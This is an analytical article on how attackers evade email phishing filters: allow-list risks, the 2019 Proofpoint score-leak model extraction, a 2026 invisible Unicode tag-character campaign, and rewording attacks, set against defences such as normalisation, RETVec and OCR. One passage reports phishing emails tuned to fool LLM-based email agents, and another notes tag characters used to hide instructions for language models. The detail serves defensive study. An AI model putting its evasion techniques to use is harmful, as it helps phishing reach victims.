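Microsoft has reduced customers' ability to make exceptions. It once let customers' mail flow rules deliver high confidence phishing, and some companies used such rules for staff training exercises and for mailboxes where security teams study attacks. Microsoft then announced a separate policy for these purposes and said that Defender would stop delivering such email under customers' own rules. It also advises administrators to review their entries for spoofed senders periodically. Microsoft's documentation shows that exceptions can let phishing through, but not how often attackers have exploited them.

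The risk grows with the length of the list. If a company exempts 300 suppliers and each has an independent 1% chance of losing control of an email account in a given year, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. With 20 suppliers, the chance is 18%.

A filter can also take a sender's good record into account and still compare each message with the threshold. Suppose a trusted supplier's mail is a tenth as likely to be phishing as the company's mail in general. Elkan's base-rate formula then lowers a 5% probability of phishing to about 0.5%, below the 2% threshold, so the filter delivers the message. It lowers a 60% probability only to 13%, so the filter still quarantines that message. An allow-list entry that overrode the verdict would deliver both, even if somebody had hijacked the supplier's account.

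## The Proofpoint score leak: copying a filter from its answers

An attacker can build a copy of a filter by sending it test messages and studying its responses. In 2019, two security consultants did this to Proofpoint's commercial spam engine, using numerical scores that Proofpoint's product had written into email headers.

### Learning from delivered and blocked mail

Graham-Cumming showed the value of feedback to spammers in 2004 with two tests on POPFile, a free Bayesian filter. The first test added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. The second test also added a web bug to each message, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words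 that could get the spam through.

Even without feedback, an attacker can find some of the personal words that Paul Graham thought spammers could not know. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) looked at uncommon words published online near his own email address and found that about 40% of them were "pure ham". This method worked less well than the web bug, but it required no test messages.

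Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned such probing into a mathematical problem. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can submit any other message to see the verdict. Each change to the attacker's ideal message has a cost, because it makes the message less persuasive. If *c*(*x*) is 1 for a blocked message and 0 for a delivered one, and *a*(*x*) is the cost of message *x*, the attacker wants the message that achieves:

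minimum of *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0

Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if the attacker can always find such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker need not reconstruct the whole filter. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold. Deciding whether a given word can ever change such a filter's verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But if every change counts equally, an attacker can efficiently find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

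To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the simulated attacker needed a median of 23 changes and 261,000 queries to get a message past a naive Bayes filter. A maximum entropy filter, which learns its weights by a different method, took 10 changes and 119,000 queries. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 but raised the changes to 34 and 12. The attacker never found a word that changed the verdict in 16% of the runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% of those against the maximum entropy filter.

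In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam delivered.

| What the attacker does | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| Takes the first useful words that testing finds | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
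| Searches for the strongest words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary use, but it gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who could find those words needed only a few of them. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for an attacker to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million spam messages delivered. If a filter protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many.

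### How a score speeds up the search

Suppose a linear filter quarantines messages that score above 50, and an attacker's test message scores 70. Adding only word A lowers the score to 62, adding only word B lowers it to 69, and adding only word C raises it to 75. An attacker who sees the scores learns all three weights (−8, −1 and +5) from three more messages. The verdicts alone would not reveal the weights, because the filter quarantines every version.

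To learn from verdicts, the attacker first has to find a message close to the threshold. If it scores 51, adding A or B gets it delivered, but the attacker cannot tell which word is stronger. Adding C to both versions shows that A is stronger, because the message with A and C scores 48 and is delivered, while the one with B and C scores 55 and is not. Lowd and Meek's search for the strongest words uses comparisons like this, which is why it takes so many queries.

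If the filter returns exact scores, each message and its score give the attacker one equation. A linear filter with 1,000 words has 1,000 unknown weights and an unknown constant, so 1,001 suitably chosen messages are enough to find them all. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues used this method to copy models offered as online services. They could also copy models that returned only labels, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

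Scores help an attacker even when the attacker cannot solve for the weights. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes attacks that try small changes to reduce the gap between the scores of the correct verdict and a wrong one. An attacker can build on a change that lowers the score from 70 to 69, even though the verdict stays the same.

### The copy of Proofpoint's engine

*42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), a talk at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September 2019, covered ways for hired attackers to use machine learning. Landers and Pearce both worked for the consultancy Silent Break Security. They released code that *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes as an attack on Proofpoint's scoring system. The code includes sets of scored emails and a program for training a copy of the system.

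Proofpoint's product could add scores to the messages it examined, in a header called X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details. If a message was for an address that did not exist, the product might still pass it to the customer's mail server. That server would then send the sender a bounce message that included the header. An outsider could therefore collect scores without a mailbox at the customer's company.

PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, explains how the consultants used the scores. They checked how the scores correlated and chose "mlxlogscore" because it was related to the spam score, the phishing score and the engine's core score. It usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages, whereas most filters give safer messages lower values. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from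 the words in each email, ignoring word order.

Once they had the copy, they could test any number of emails on their own computer without Proofpoint seeing them. They looked for words that strongly raised or lowered the predicted score and used what they learned to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real system.

PromptRiskDB and AVID both describe this as bypassing the live system, but a better score does not always mean delivery, and neither record gives the number of emails that reached an inbox. The official vulnerability entry, as recorded in OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), states only that the insights let an attacker write emails that receive preferable scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

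### Why a copy shares the original's weaknesses

Two filters trained on similar mail tend to learn the same associations. If invoices from real suppliers teach one filter to associate accounting terms with legitimate mail, they will probably teach another the same. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) notes that attacks designed on a copy can work on the original even when the attacker does not know the original's architecture, but that the copy's training data must closely resemble the original's.

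A copy trained on the original filter's scores can also learn the filter's mistakes, which is useful to an attacker. *HODA* (2021) distinguishes stealing a model, where the thief wants an accurate classifier, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants one that agrees with the target. If the filter wrongly treats a phrase as innocent, an attacker would rather have a copy that repeats the error than a more accurate one that corrects it.

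An attack that fools a copy of a filter may fail against the original, even if the two agree on ordinary examples. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, point out that earlier copies of antivirus programs often matched the originals' verdicts without identifying what had triggered them, so a change that fooled the copy might leave the real trigger in place.

Results for email agents built on language models are also uneven. *AgentPhishing* (2026) tuned phishing emails against one agent and tried them on others. Grok 4.20 recognised only 17% of the emails tuned against it. Qwen3.7-Plus did no better on those emails, but GPT-5.4 recognised 91% of them. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised every email, regardless of which agent the email was tuned against. The percentages suggest that each test used only about a dozen emails, so small differences between agents mean little.

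### Proofpoint's reply

In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint acknowledges that the issue affected all versions of its Email Protection product but disputes its importance. The copied score was an interim result in an engine called MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. MLX detected only spam, not viruses or other malware. The vast majority of customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, which Proofpoint says protected it from this kind of copying. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. A separate product, Targeted Attack Protection, was unaffected.

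To stop the leak, Proofpoint recommended recipient verification, which prevents mail for invalid addresses from reaching the server that creates the bounces. Customers could also stop adding the score header, and Proofpoint said doing so would not make the filter less effective.

These two measures address the finding most directly because they cut off the supply of scores. But they work only for customers who adopt them, and they cannot take back scores already collected. Recipient verification also leaves the header on delivered mail, where anyone with access to a protected mailbox may be able to read it.

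It is a weaker answer to say that the score was an interim one. The consultants chose it because it was related to the scores they cared about, and a related score is enough to show which words help. However, the score's interim status counts against any claim that a better score alone proves a bypass.

An email that MLX rates as safe may still fail another engine's check, which limits the damage but doesn't disprove the finding. A customer who relied on MLX alone would not have had that protection. The newer engine scores emails separately for each recipient, which is a stronger safeguard because words that help an email reach one recipient may not help it reach the next.

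How much the five-minute updates help depends on what they change. A new rule that blocks a known campaign may leave the copy's word weights as useful as before. In Lowd and Meek's tests, adding words to spam reduced the amount blocked by between 63% and 99.9%, but after retraining on messages that contained those words, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally.

Yang and colleagues found evidence that a copy can stay accurate for much longer than five minutes. They copied 11 antivirus products using only their verdicts of "malicious" or "benign", and the copies agreed with the products 97.43% of the time on average. Over seven months, agreement fell by only 1.59%. These products mostly detected files by a few fixed patterns, which may last longer than the signs of a spam campaign. Yang and colleagues also used an average of about 67 queries per malware sample. That is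 easy with an antivirus program on one's own computer, but conspicuous if every query is an email to another company.

Proofpoint rated the vulnerability 3.7 out of 10, or low. The rating includes a small loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity, so it covers the leaked scores but not any malicious email they help to deliver. Adding a low integrity impact to the standard formula would raise the rating to 4.8, or medium. Proofpoint also classified the attack code as functional and the report as confirmed.

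### Limiting what outsiders can learn

In 2006, Graham-Cumming had already named bounce messages, server error messages and web bugs as feedback that filters should deny to spammers. Bursztein advises providers to withhold confidence values and detailed error codes, delay any feedback they give, and limit how often anyone can test messages.

Withholding scores is difficult because administrators use them. Proofpoint says customers mainly use its header to see scoring results in other services. Palo Alto Networks' *X-Forefront-Antispam-Report has flagged this email as a potential threat* describes an alert that the company's security product raises when Microsoft's equivalent header marks an email as a threat. *Advanced phishing attack missed by Proofpoint Darktrace*, published by Proofpoint's competitor Abnormal, reprints the Proofpoint header of a phishing email that got through, including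 its phishing score of 0. Without the header, an administrator investigating such a miss would have to look elsewhere for the reason.

A company could keep the scores in a log that only administrators can open and leave only the verdict in the message. Other security products would then need access to the log. Reporting "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number would reveal less, but an attacker could still probe two boundaries, rather than the one exposed by the verdict alone.

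Written explanations can leak information too. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the verdict, such as removing the link from a blocked message. Attackers want this information, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes research on copying models from such explanations. It is safest to give the explanations to verified administrators and not to senders, though an attacker who buys the product might still obtain them.

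Delay works best against an attacker who needs each answer before choosing the next test. A ten-step search takes ten days if every answer takes a day. But Lowd and Meek note that an attacker can run much of their search in parallel, so the delay adds far less time. Delay does a company little harm if only outsiders have to wait, but an administrator trying to release an urgent invoice needs the explanation at once.

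An attacker can get around limits on testing by using more accounts, just as with caps on votes. At 20 test messages a day, the 3,083 queries in Lowd and Meek's quicker attack on the naive Bayes filter would take one account 154 days, but 100 accounts could finish in two. A corporate filter is less exposed to this because outsiders cannot create mailboxes there, but a strict limit on incoming mail could also delay a supplier's batch of invoices.

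Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter give some wrong answers on purpose. If it randomly reversed 10% of its verdicts, an attacker could send each test three times and take the majority result, which would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The company would still get the extra 10% of errors.

Closing every channel would not stop an attacker from building a substitute from other data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attackers turning to other data when they lose access to a model's answers. *FRAME* (2025) is a method for ranking risks to machine-learning systems. In its assessment of an email malware classifier, it ranks attacks through a substitute trained on similar public data second. Attacks through a substitute trained on the classifier's real training data rank third, because that data is harder to get.

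Keeping a filter's design secret does not prevent this kind of copying either. Proofpoint's *AI Model Card* (2026) leaves out the company's training methods to protect its detection methods, but the consultants in 2019 did not need to know how Proofpoint trained its engine. The card does not discuss score disclosure or model copying, but it does describe how analysts correct the models' errors and feed those corrections into retraining. This could make an old copy less useful if the analysts see the messages attackers wrote with its help.

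## The 2026 invisible-character campaign: evasion by reformatting

A sender who knows nothing about a filter's word weights can still evade it by changing a message's encoding without changing its appearance. In September 2026, Microsoft reported a phishing campaign that used this method in millions of emails a day. The sender put invisible characters inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the ordinary word, but a filter might not recognise it.

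### Rendered and encoded text

The Unicode standard assigns a number to every character. Computers store text as these numbers, and a mail program renders them as shapes on the screen. People read the rendered message, but most classifiers work on the encoded text.

*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) points out that one rendered message can have many encodings. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different character codes but look the same in most fonts. If each letter of a seven-letter word had one look-alike, there would be 128 ways to encode the word without changing its appearance. Invisible characters add many more, so a filter can't list every disguised version of a suspicious word.

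Phishing senders have used invisible characters for years. Microsoft (2021) described campaigns that used them to break up keywords in subject lines and message bodies. The SANS Internet Storm Center found a phishing email with soft hyphens in its subject line. A soft hyphen marks where a word may break at the end of a line and is normally invisible elsewhere.

The 2026 campaign used characters from a Unicode block called Tags, which contains an invisible copy of each ordinary keyboard character. Unicode created the block to mark the language of a text but has largely abandoned that use. In 2025 the characters became well known as a way to hide instructions for language models, and Microsoft discovered the campaign while searching email for such instructions. In the messages Microsoft examined, the sender had only put the invisible copy of the space between the letters of financial terms,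 and there were no hidden instructions.

### How one character hides a word

The simplest filters look for a fixed string of letters. A rule that searches for "funding" does not match if an invisible character sits between "fun" and "ding".

If a word-counting filter such as SpamBayes did not remove the invisible character, it would treat the altered word as a new one. SpamBayes ignores words that were not in its training data, so the sender would remove a piece of evidence without having to add innocent words.

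Neural classifiers usually split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of whole words and word fragments. A common word like "funding" may have its own token, which the classifier has learned to associate with loan offers. If the sender inserts the tag character after "fun", the tokeniser may instead produce "fun", a rare or unknown token, and "ding". The classifier has learned other associations for these pieces, so the message may look less like a loan scam. The classifier can still use unaltered words, such as "business" and "credit", so the effect depends on how many important words the sender splits.

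None of these filters would be affected if the software removed the invisible character before looking at the text.

### The volume sent and the evasion achieved

Microsoft's search rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. 8 February was a Sunday, and the campaign later paused almost completely at weekends, but matches had also been low on the preceding weekdays. In the first weeks, the rule matched between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday. The daily count had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May, though some messages still appeared in June.

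The count peaked on 26 February. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that a chart caption in Microsoft's report gives the peak as 11 February, but that chart covers only the two weeks around the start of the campaign, so both dates can be correct.

These figures count messages that reached Microsoft's systems, whether or not they reached an inbox. According to Microsoft, its filter flagged over 99% of them through layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters. These layers included sender and link reputation, authentication checks, brand-impersonation detectors, and machine-learning classifiers. If the same rate held on the peak day, they missed fewer than 24,000 of the 2.37 million messages, and other checks may have caught some of those.

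The evasion seems to have failed against Microsoft's filter, as TNW concludes, but the characters may still have helped some emails get through. Suppose 0.2% of the emails would have got through without the characters and 0.8% got through with them. The filter would still have caught over 99%, but the characters would have quadrupled the number delivered, from 4,000 to 16,000 for every 2 million sent. To measure their effect, Microsoft would have to run the same emails through its filter with and without the characters, and it has published no such comparison. Other companies' filters may have done better or worse.

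The campaign's length is not good evidence of success either. Sending the mail probably cost little, and the sender used the characters in only one phase of a longer operation. The security company Fortra had reported on the operation in September 2025, when it was targeting US Small Business Administration loan applicants, and it continued after the sender largely stopped using the characters.

### Borrowing a marketing platform's reputation

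The sender also tried to evade filters that check where mail comes from. On 9 February, the emails came from 148 finance-themed domains, and the 20 busiest had names built from 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". The busiest domain accounted for about 2% of that day's matches, so blocking domains one at a time would have achieved little.

The mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform, which rewrote the links in each message to pass through its own tracking domains. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the mail came from a single block of the platform's network addresses. A filter could not safely block those addresses or domains, because legitimate newsletters use them too.

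ActiveCampaign replied that it had tested the technique on its own content-moderation systems. It said that messages received the same verdicts with or without invisible characters, and that the systems treated heavy use of the characters as suspicious. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the platform relayed so much of the campaign. If its systems accept an ordinary-looking offer of business funding, giving the altered version the same verdict means accepting it too. ActiveCampaign also didn't say whether the systems already treated the characters as suspicious in February.

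### Why the characters gave the sender away

Ordinary email almost never contains tag characters, so a filter that looks for them can use them as evidence against the sender. Even SpamBayes could learn from the split version of "funding". One labelled spam message containing it would raise the split word's score from a neutral 0.5 to 0.75, and ten would raise it to 0.95. Legitimate mail would not contain the split word, so it would not bring the score back down. The sender could put the character in a different place each time, but a single rule that detects any tag character would catch every version.

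Microsoft's first rule flagged legitimate messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Unicode encodes each of these emojis as a plain black flag followed by tag characters that spell a code for the country. For Wales, the hidden letters are "gbwls", followed by an end marker. Microsoft changed the rule to allow these sequences.

Most of the remaining matches were harmless. They came from email-security products, mailbox providers, and researchers who were testing or forwarding messages with the characters. During the campaign, about 96% of matches fitted the pattern of finance-themed senders. The rule's precision had risen mainly because the base rate of phishing had risen, so a match on a quiet day is much weaker evidence of phishing than a match during a campaign. For high precision, Microsoft recommends combining the rule with the sender-name pattern.

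### Other ways to reformat a message

Invisible characters are only one way to make an email's source code differ from what the reader sees. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inspected 386 phishing emails that users had reported to a French organisation in 2024. They compared each email's source code with its appearance in common mail programs and counted the methods of disguise.

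| Method | What it exploits | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Main text inside an image | A filter may read only encoded text | 47% |
| A different plain-text version | The recipient sees one version, but a filter may read the other | 21% |
| Meaningful text hidden by formatting | A filter may count words the recipient cannot see | 15% |
| Long random strings hidden by formatting | The strings disturb a filter's statistics | 15% |
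| Words split by formatting tags | The tags have no visible effect but interrupt the word | 4% |
| Look-alike characters | Different characters can have the same shape | 0.3% |

Only one of the emails used look-alike characters. In a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 1.4%. The sample also consists of emails that people saw and reported, so it probably underrepresents methods that filters catch easily.

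Some of these methods remove suspicious evidence from the text by splitting a word or moving it into an image. Others leave the suspicious words in place but add evidence of legitimacy, such as a hidden passage from a news article. A sender can do both, and Dalmiere and colleagues found that emails with their text in an image often also had an unrelated plain-text version.

An email can contain a plain-text version and a formatted version of the same message, and most mail programs display the formatted one. If a filter reads only the plain-text version, the sender can put harmless text there and the phishing link in the formatted version.

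A trick once used against Gmail exploited a similar mismatch. According to Bursztein, a spammer noticed that when an email contained the same attachment part several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable domain names, hoping the classifier would count them in the message's favour. A filter can prevent this by following the mail program's display rules or by treating hidden parts as suspicious. The first approach is harder for a company whose staff use several mail programs.

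QR codes hide a link in a pattern. The recipient's phone can decode the pattern, but a filter that searches only the text finds no link. The phone may also be outside the company's web protections.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails collected between June 2025 and June 2026 and found that 6.5% carried images. Only 1,288 of the 272,124 images, about 0.5%, were classed as QR codes. This is probably an undercount, because each image received only one label and a picture of a letter containing a QR code could count as a document.

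The 6.5% figure is much lower than the 47% in the French sample. One likely reason is that Park and colleagues counted only images stored in the email itself, not images loaded from a website. The two collections also came from different countries and reporting systems, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for a particular company's mail.

Dalmiere and colleagues also ran their emails through SpamAssassin. Emails with text in images tended to get lower spam scores, while those with badly formed HTML (the code that formats an email) tended to get higher ones. This suggests that putting text in images helps a sender, but senders who do so may also differ in other ways that affect the score.

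### Normalising the text

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the filter classifies it. In the 2026 campaign, removing the tag characters would have restored the word "funding" exactly. Normalisation takes little computing power, and Microsoft recommends doing it before any keyword or pattern matching.

Unicode defines four normalisation forms, which standardise characters that Unicode treats as equivalent, as *Data interference* (2025) explains. One form combines the letter "e" and a separate accent into a single "é", and another turns some stylised letters into ordinary ones. None of the four removes tag characters or turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", so applying one of them is not enough to make text safe.

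A filter can handle look-alike characters with a table that the Unicode Consortium maintains. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) describes the table as a way to convert confusable strings into one encoding. Converting all text this way would damage legitimate mail in Russian or Greek. Converting only words that mix alphabets would be safer, but it would miss a disguised word written entirely in one alphabet.

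It is also hard to make a complete list of invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found 130 invisible in all three. It warns that a character may be invisible in one program and visible in another. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji or controlling how Persian letters connect. A filter can preserve these uses by normalising only the copy it classifies and delivering the original message.

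The subject line found by the SANS Internet Storm Center contained soft hyphens and was split into several separately encoded pieces. A filter would have to decode the pieces, join them and remove the hyphens before it searched for keywords.

Removing invisible characters also destroys the evidence that someone inserted them, so a filter should count them first. In an experiment, though, it can be better to discard that evidence. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) describes a detector of business email fraud trained on 7,990 emails. Of the fraudulent emails, 30% contained look-alike or invisible characters. The detector normalised every email first because it could otherwise have learned to recognise the characters instead of the fraud, which would have inflated its results.

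### Encoders that recognise altered words

Google developed RETVec, a system that converts words into numbers for a classifier, so that small spelling changes would affect the classifier less. According to *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the system writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits. It takes up to 16 characters per word, which gives 384 digits, and a small neural network condenses them into 256 numbers.

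The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages, with 16 altered and 4 unaltered versions of each. The alterations included missing or swapped letters, look-alike characters and randomly inserted characters. They trained the network to give versions of the same word similar numbers, so a classifier can recognise an altered word even if it has never seen that alteration.

To test this, the researchers trained small classifiers to sort news articles by topic and attacked them with three programs that alter characters.

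| | RETVec | SentencePiece, a common subword tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attacks | 93.7% | 89.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 51.7% | 25.8% |
| Share of attacks that succeeded | 44.8% | 71.3% |

RETVec did clearly better, but nearly half of the attacks against it still succeeded. Success rates varied widely between attack programs, with one succeeding only 10% of the time against RETVec and another 68%.

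A test on Google's spam data is closer to the problem of phishing. The researchers replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in one of Google's spam classifiers and kept everything else the same. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.80%, recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points, and the classifier caught 38% of the spam it had previously missed. By these figures, it went from missing about 134 of every 10,000 spam messages to missing about 83.

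In a blog post, Google (2023) described the result in Gmail as a 38% improvement in the spam detection rate, which makes the change sound much larger. The change still matters because Gmail handles an enormous amount of mail. Google also reported 19.4% fewer false positives and an 83% reduction in the use of its AI processors, so in this case the stronger defence needed less computing power. The main drawback is that an operator has to retrain the classifier to use RETVec.

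The spam test did not measure altered words separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from catching them. RETVec can represent tag characters, but most of the characters inserted during its training came from a part of Unicode that excludes tag characters. Removing invisible characters first is still useful because they use up some of the 16 characters that RETVec reads in each word.

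Large language models may also handle unusual characters well, but the evidence is limited. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), several models correctly classified emails containing such characters in 42 of 45 attempts. The test included only five of these emails, and the characters were accidentally left by old mail systems, not added to evade detection.

### Reading the picture of a message

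A filter can also render the message as an image and extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR). This removes invisible characters, turns look-alikes into ordinary letters, and makes text inside images readable. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) proposed OCR as a general defence against such attacks, and Microsoft's filter can use it.

Hossary and Tomasin (2025), in *VBSF*, tested the idea on 7,809 emails, slightly more than half of them legitimate. They gave six types of classifier either the email's source code or the text that OCR extracted from its image. With the OCR text, one classifier's accuracy rose from 80% to 96%, but the other five gained at most two percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from removing formatting code, which a filter can do with much less computation without OCR. Only a few of the emails contained deliberate tricks,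 so the test provides little evidence about disguised mail in particular.

Their full system combined two text classifiers with one that processed the image itself, and reached 98.3% accuracy. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 1.2% and a false-negative rate of 0.5%. These add up to the total error of 1.7%, so they appear to be shares of all the emails tested. If the test set had the same mix as the whole collection, the system wrongly flagged about 2.3% of legitimate mail. For the company in the first section, with 500 phishing emails among 100,000 messages, that rate would put more than 2,300 legitimate messages in quarantine and bring precision below 20%.

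OCR can also be attacked. Boucher and colleagues used combining marks, Unicode characters that add an accent to the letter before them and, unlike tag characters, show up in the image. They placed a classifier for abusive comments behind an OCR program and searched for the most damaging accents. With up to five marks per comment, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to push it below 50%.

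People could still read the altered text. In a survey of 194 people, more than 93% correctly judged each of six sentences that the classifier had misclassified. But the survey did not ask whether they would trust a message from their bank that was full of stray accents. The attack also needed the classifier's scores for hundreds of trial versions of each comment, and email senders can rarely get such scores.

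Boucher and colleagues recommend removing combining marks before rendering the text, which stops this attack. However, removing them can change the meaning of words in languages that rely on them. It also doesn't help when the attacker supplies an image, because the distortion is part of the picture. Dalmiere and colleagues found no deliberately distorted text in their sample, so senders may not have needed that technique.

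Rendering every email and running OCR takes far more computing power than removing a few characters. The operator also has to choose fonts and divide long messages into images of a suitable size, and dividing them badly can cut words in half. The filter still needs the original code, because an image shows a link's text but not its address.

The data from Park and colleagues suggest that a filter could save much of this effort by rendering only some of the mail. Among phishing emails with images, 43.5% had no request in their text, so a filter might need the image to find the request. These made up less than 3% of all the phishing emails they studied. However, their count excludes images stored on websites, which the filter would have to download to read. Some of those images could also be web bugs, which would alert the sender when downloaded.

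## Tests of evasion by rewording

Normalisation can undo a change of encoding, but it does nothing against rewording. A sender can change most of the words in a phishing email while keeping the request to the victim the same. In experiments, rewording has got many phishing emails past classifiers that judge only the text, although the results depend heavily on the classifier and the rewriting method. Researchers have rarely checked whether the reworded emails would still fool anyone.

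### Ways to reword a request

Suppose an email tells Alice to confirm her password through a link or lose her mailbox. The sender could disguise this request in several ways.

| Method | Example | Likely effect on a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Added innocuous words | Ordinary business text surrounds the request | Signs of legitimate mail offset the suspicious words |
| Synonyms | "Confirm your password" becomes "validate your credentials" | Less suspicious words replace the ones it has learned |
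| Misspellings | "Password" loses a letter | It may not know the altered word |
| Full paraphrase | A threat becomes a polite reminder from a colleague | Most of the familiar wording disappears |
| Translation | The request arrives in Spanish | A classifier trained on English recognises few words |

Early research concentrated on added words. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. SpamBayes, a free filter, labelled 978 versions "unsure" and none ham (legitimate mail) when they contained 100 random dictionary words, but it labelled 943 ham when they contained 100 common English words instead. CRM114, another free filter, caught every version.

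Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the emails in Wittel and Wu's test had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the test for the SpamBayes developers. With 50 common words, 319 of Meyer's 1,000 versions passed as ham, compared with none of Wittel and Wu's. But Meyer's filter had given the original spam a score of only 0.93, so a small drop was enough to take it below the spam threshold of 0.9.

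The "good word" attacks that Lowd and Meek published in 2005 are harder to dismiss, because the filters they tested used header features as well as text. They found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Adding words that were common in news articles but rare in spam worked much better.

In 2007, Karlberger and colleagues automated synonym substitution. Their program looked up suspicious words in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and tried to choose a synonym that fitted the sentence. If a word had no usable synonym, the program changed characters instead. The researchers tested the results on SpamAssassin, Gmail and a third filter.

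### Misspelled phishing and a spelling corrector

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested whether correcting an email's spelling before classifying it would defeat such changes. They trained their classifiers on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and legitimate Enron emails. The main test used 4,491 phishing emails from 2015 to 2024 and 22,458 later Enron emails.

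The filter first removes numbers, punctuation and very common words, replaces links and addresses with placeholders, and translates foreign text into English. The defence adds a spelling corrector, which changes up to two characters in a word, and a program that splits words that have run together, such as "travelagency". The filter then turns each word into 100 numbers that reflect the contexts in which the word usually appears, averages these numbers across the email's words, and passes the result to a classifier.

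The researchers' headline result, from a small neural network, is an accuracy of 94.26% and an F1 of 84.39%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network caught about 4,182 phishing emails, missed 309 and wrongly flagged 1,238 legitimate ones, giving a recall of 93% and a precision of 77%. Accuracy, unlike F1, also counts the 21,220 legitimate emails that the network correctly let through. When phishing is the smaller class, these emails can keep accuracy high even if many of the flagged messages are legitimate. If only 0.5% of the mail were phishing, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 94% but an F1 of 14%.

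On this unaltered mail, the same type of network did better without the spelling defence, with 95.37% accuracy and an F1 of 86.64%. The defence caught about 136 more phishing emails but wrongly flagged about 435 more legitimate ones. A spelling corrector may change unusual names and technical terms into other words, which would affect business mail in particular. In this test, the defence lowered F1 in 6 of the 15 combinations of features and classifier that Kulal and colleagues tried, although they write that it consistently improved their models.

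### Four automated attacks

Kulal and colleagues then attacked the classifiers with 498 of the phishing emails, using four programs that find the words that most influence the verdict and alter their characters until the classifier accepts the email. DeepWordBug makes up to 30 single-character edits. Pruthi imitates typing errors and changes at most one character per word. TextBugger must keep the text similar in meaning, as measured by another model. The researchers' own attack combines look-alike characters with up to 16 edits.

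The programs attacked the classifier directly. The researchers then cleaned the emails that had fooled it and classified them again. The table's last two columns add the emails recovered by cleaning to those on which the attack had failed. This assumes that cleaning would not have changed the verdict on the emails in the second group.

| Attack | Caught before cleaning, with the defence | Caught after cleaning, with the defence | Caught after cleaning, without the defence |
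|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | – |
| DeepWordBug | 5% | 78% | 40% |
| Pruthi | 77% | 83% | 87% |
| TextBugger | 5% | 57% | 60% |
| Researchers' own | 11% | 79% | 49% |

The spelling defence greatly improved detection under two attacks but slightly reduced it under the other two. Kulal and colleagues emphasise the share of successful attacks that cleaning reversed, which was 89% for DeepWordBug. That measure makes the defence look better than it was, because the network trained with the defence was easier to fool before cleaning. DeepWordBug reduced that network's detection to 5%, compared with 29% for the network trained without the defence.

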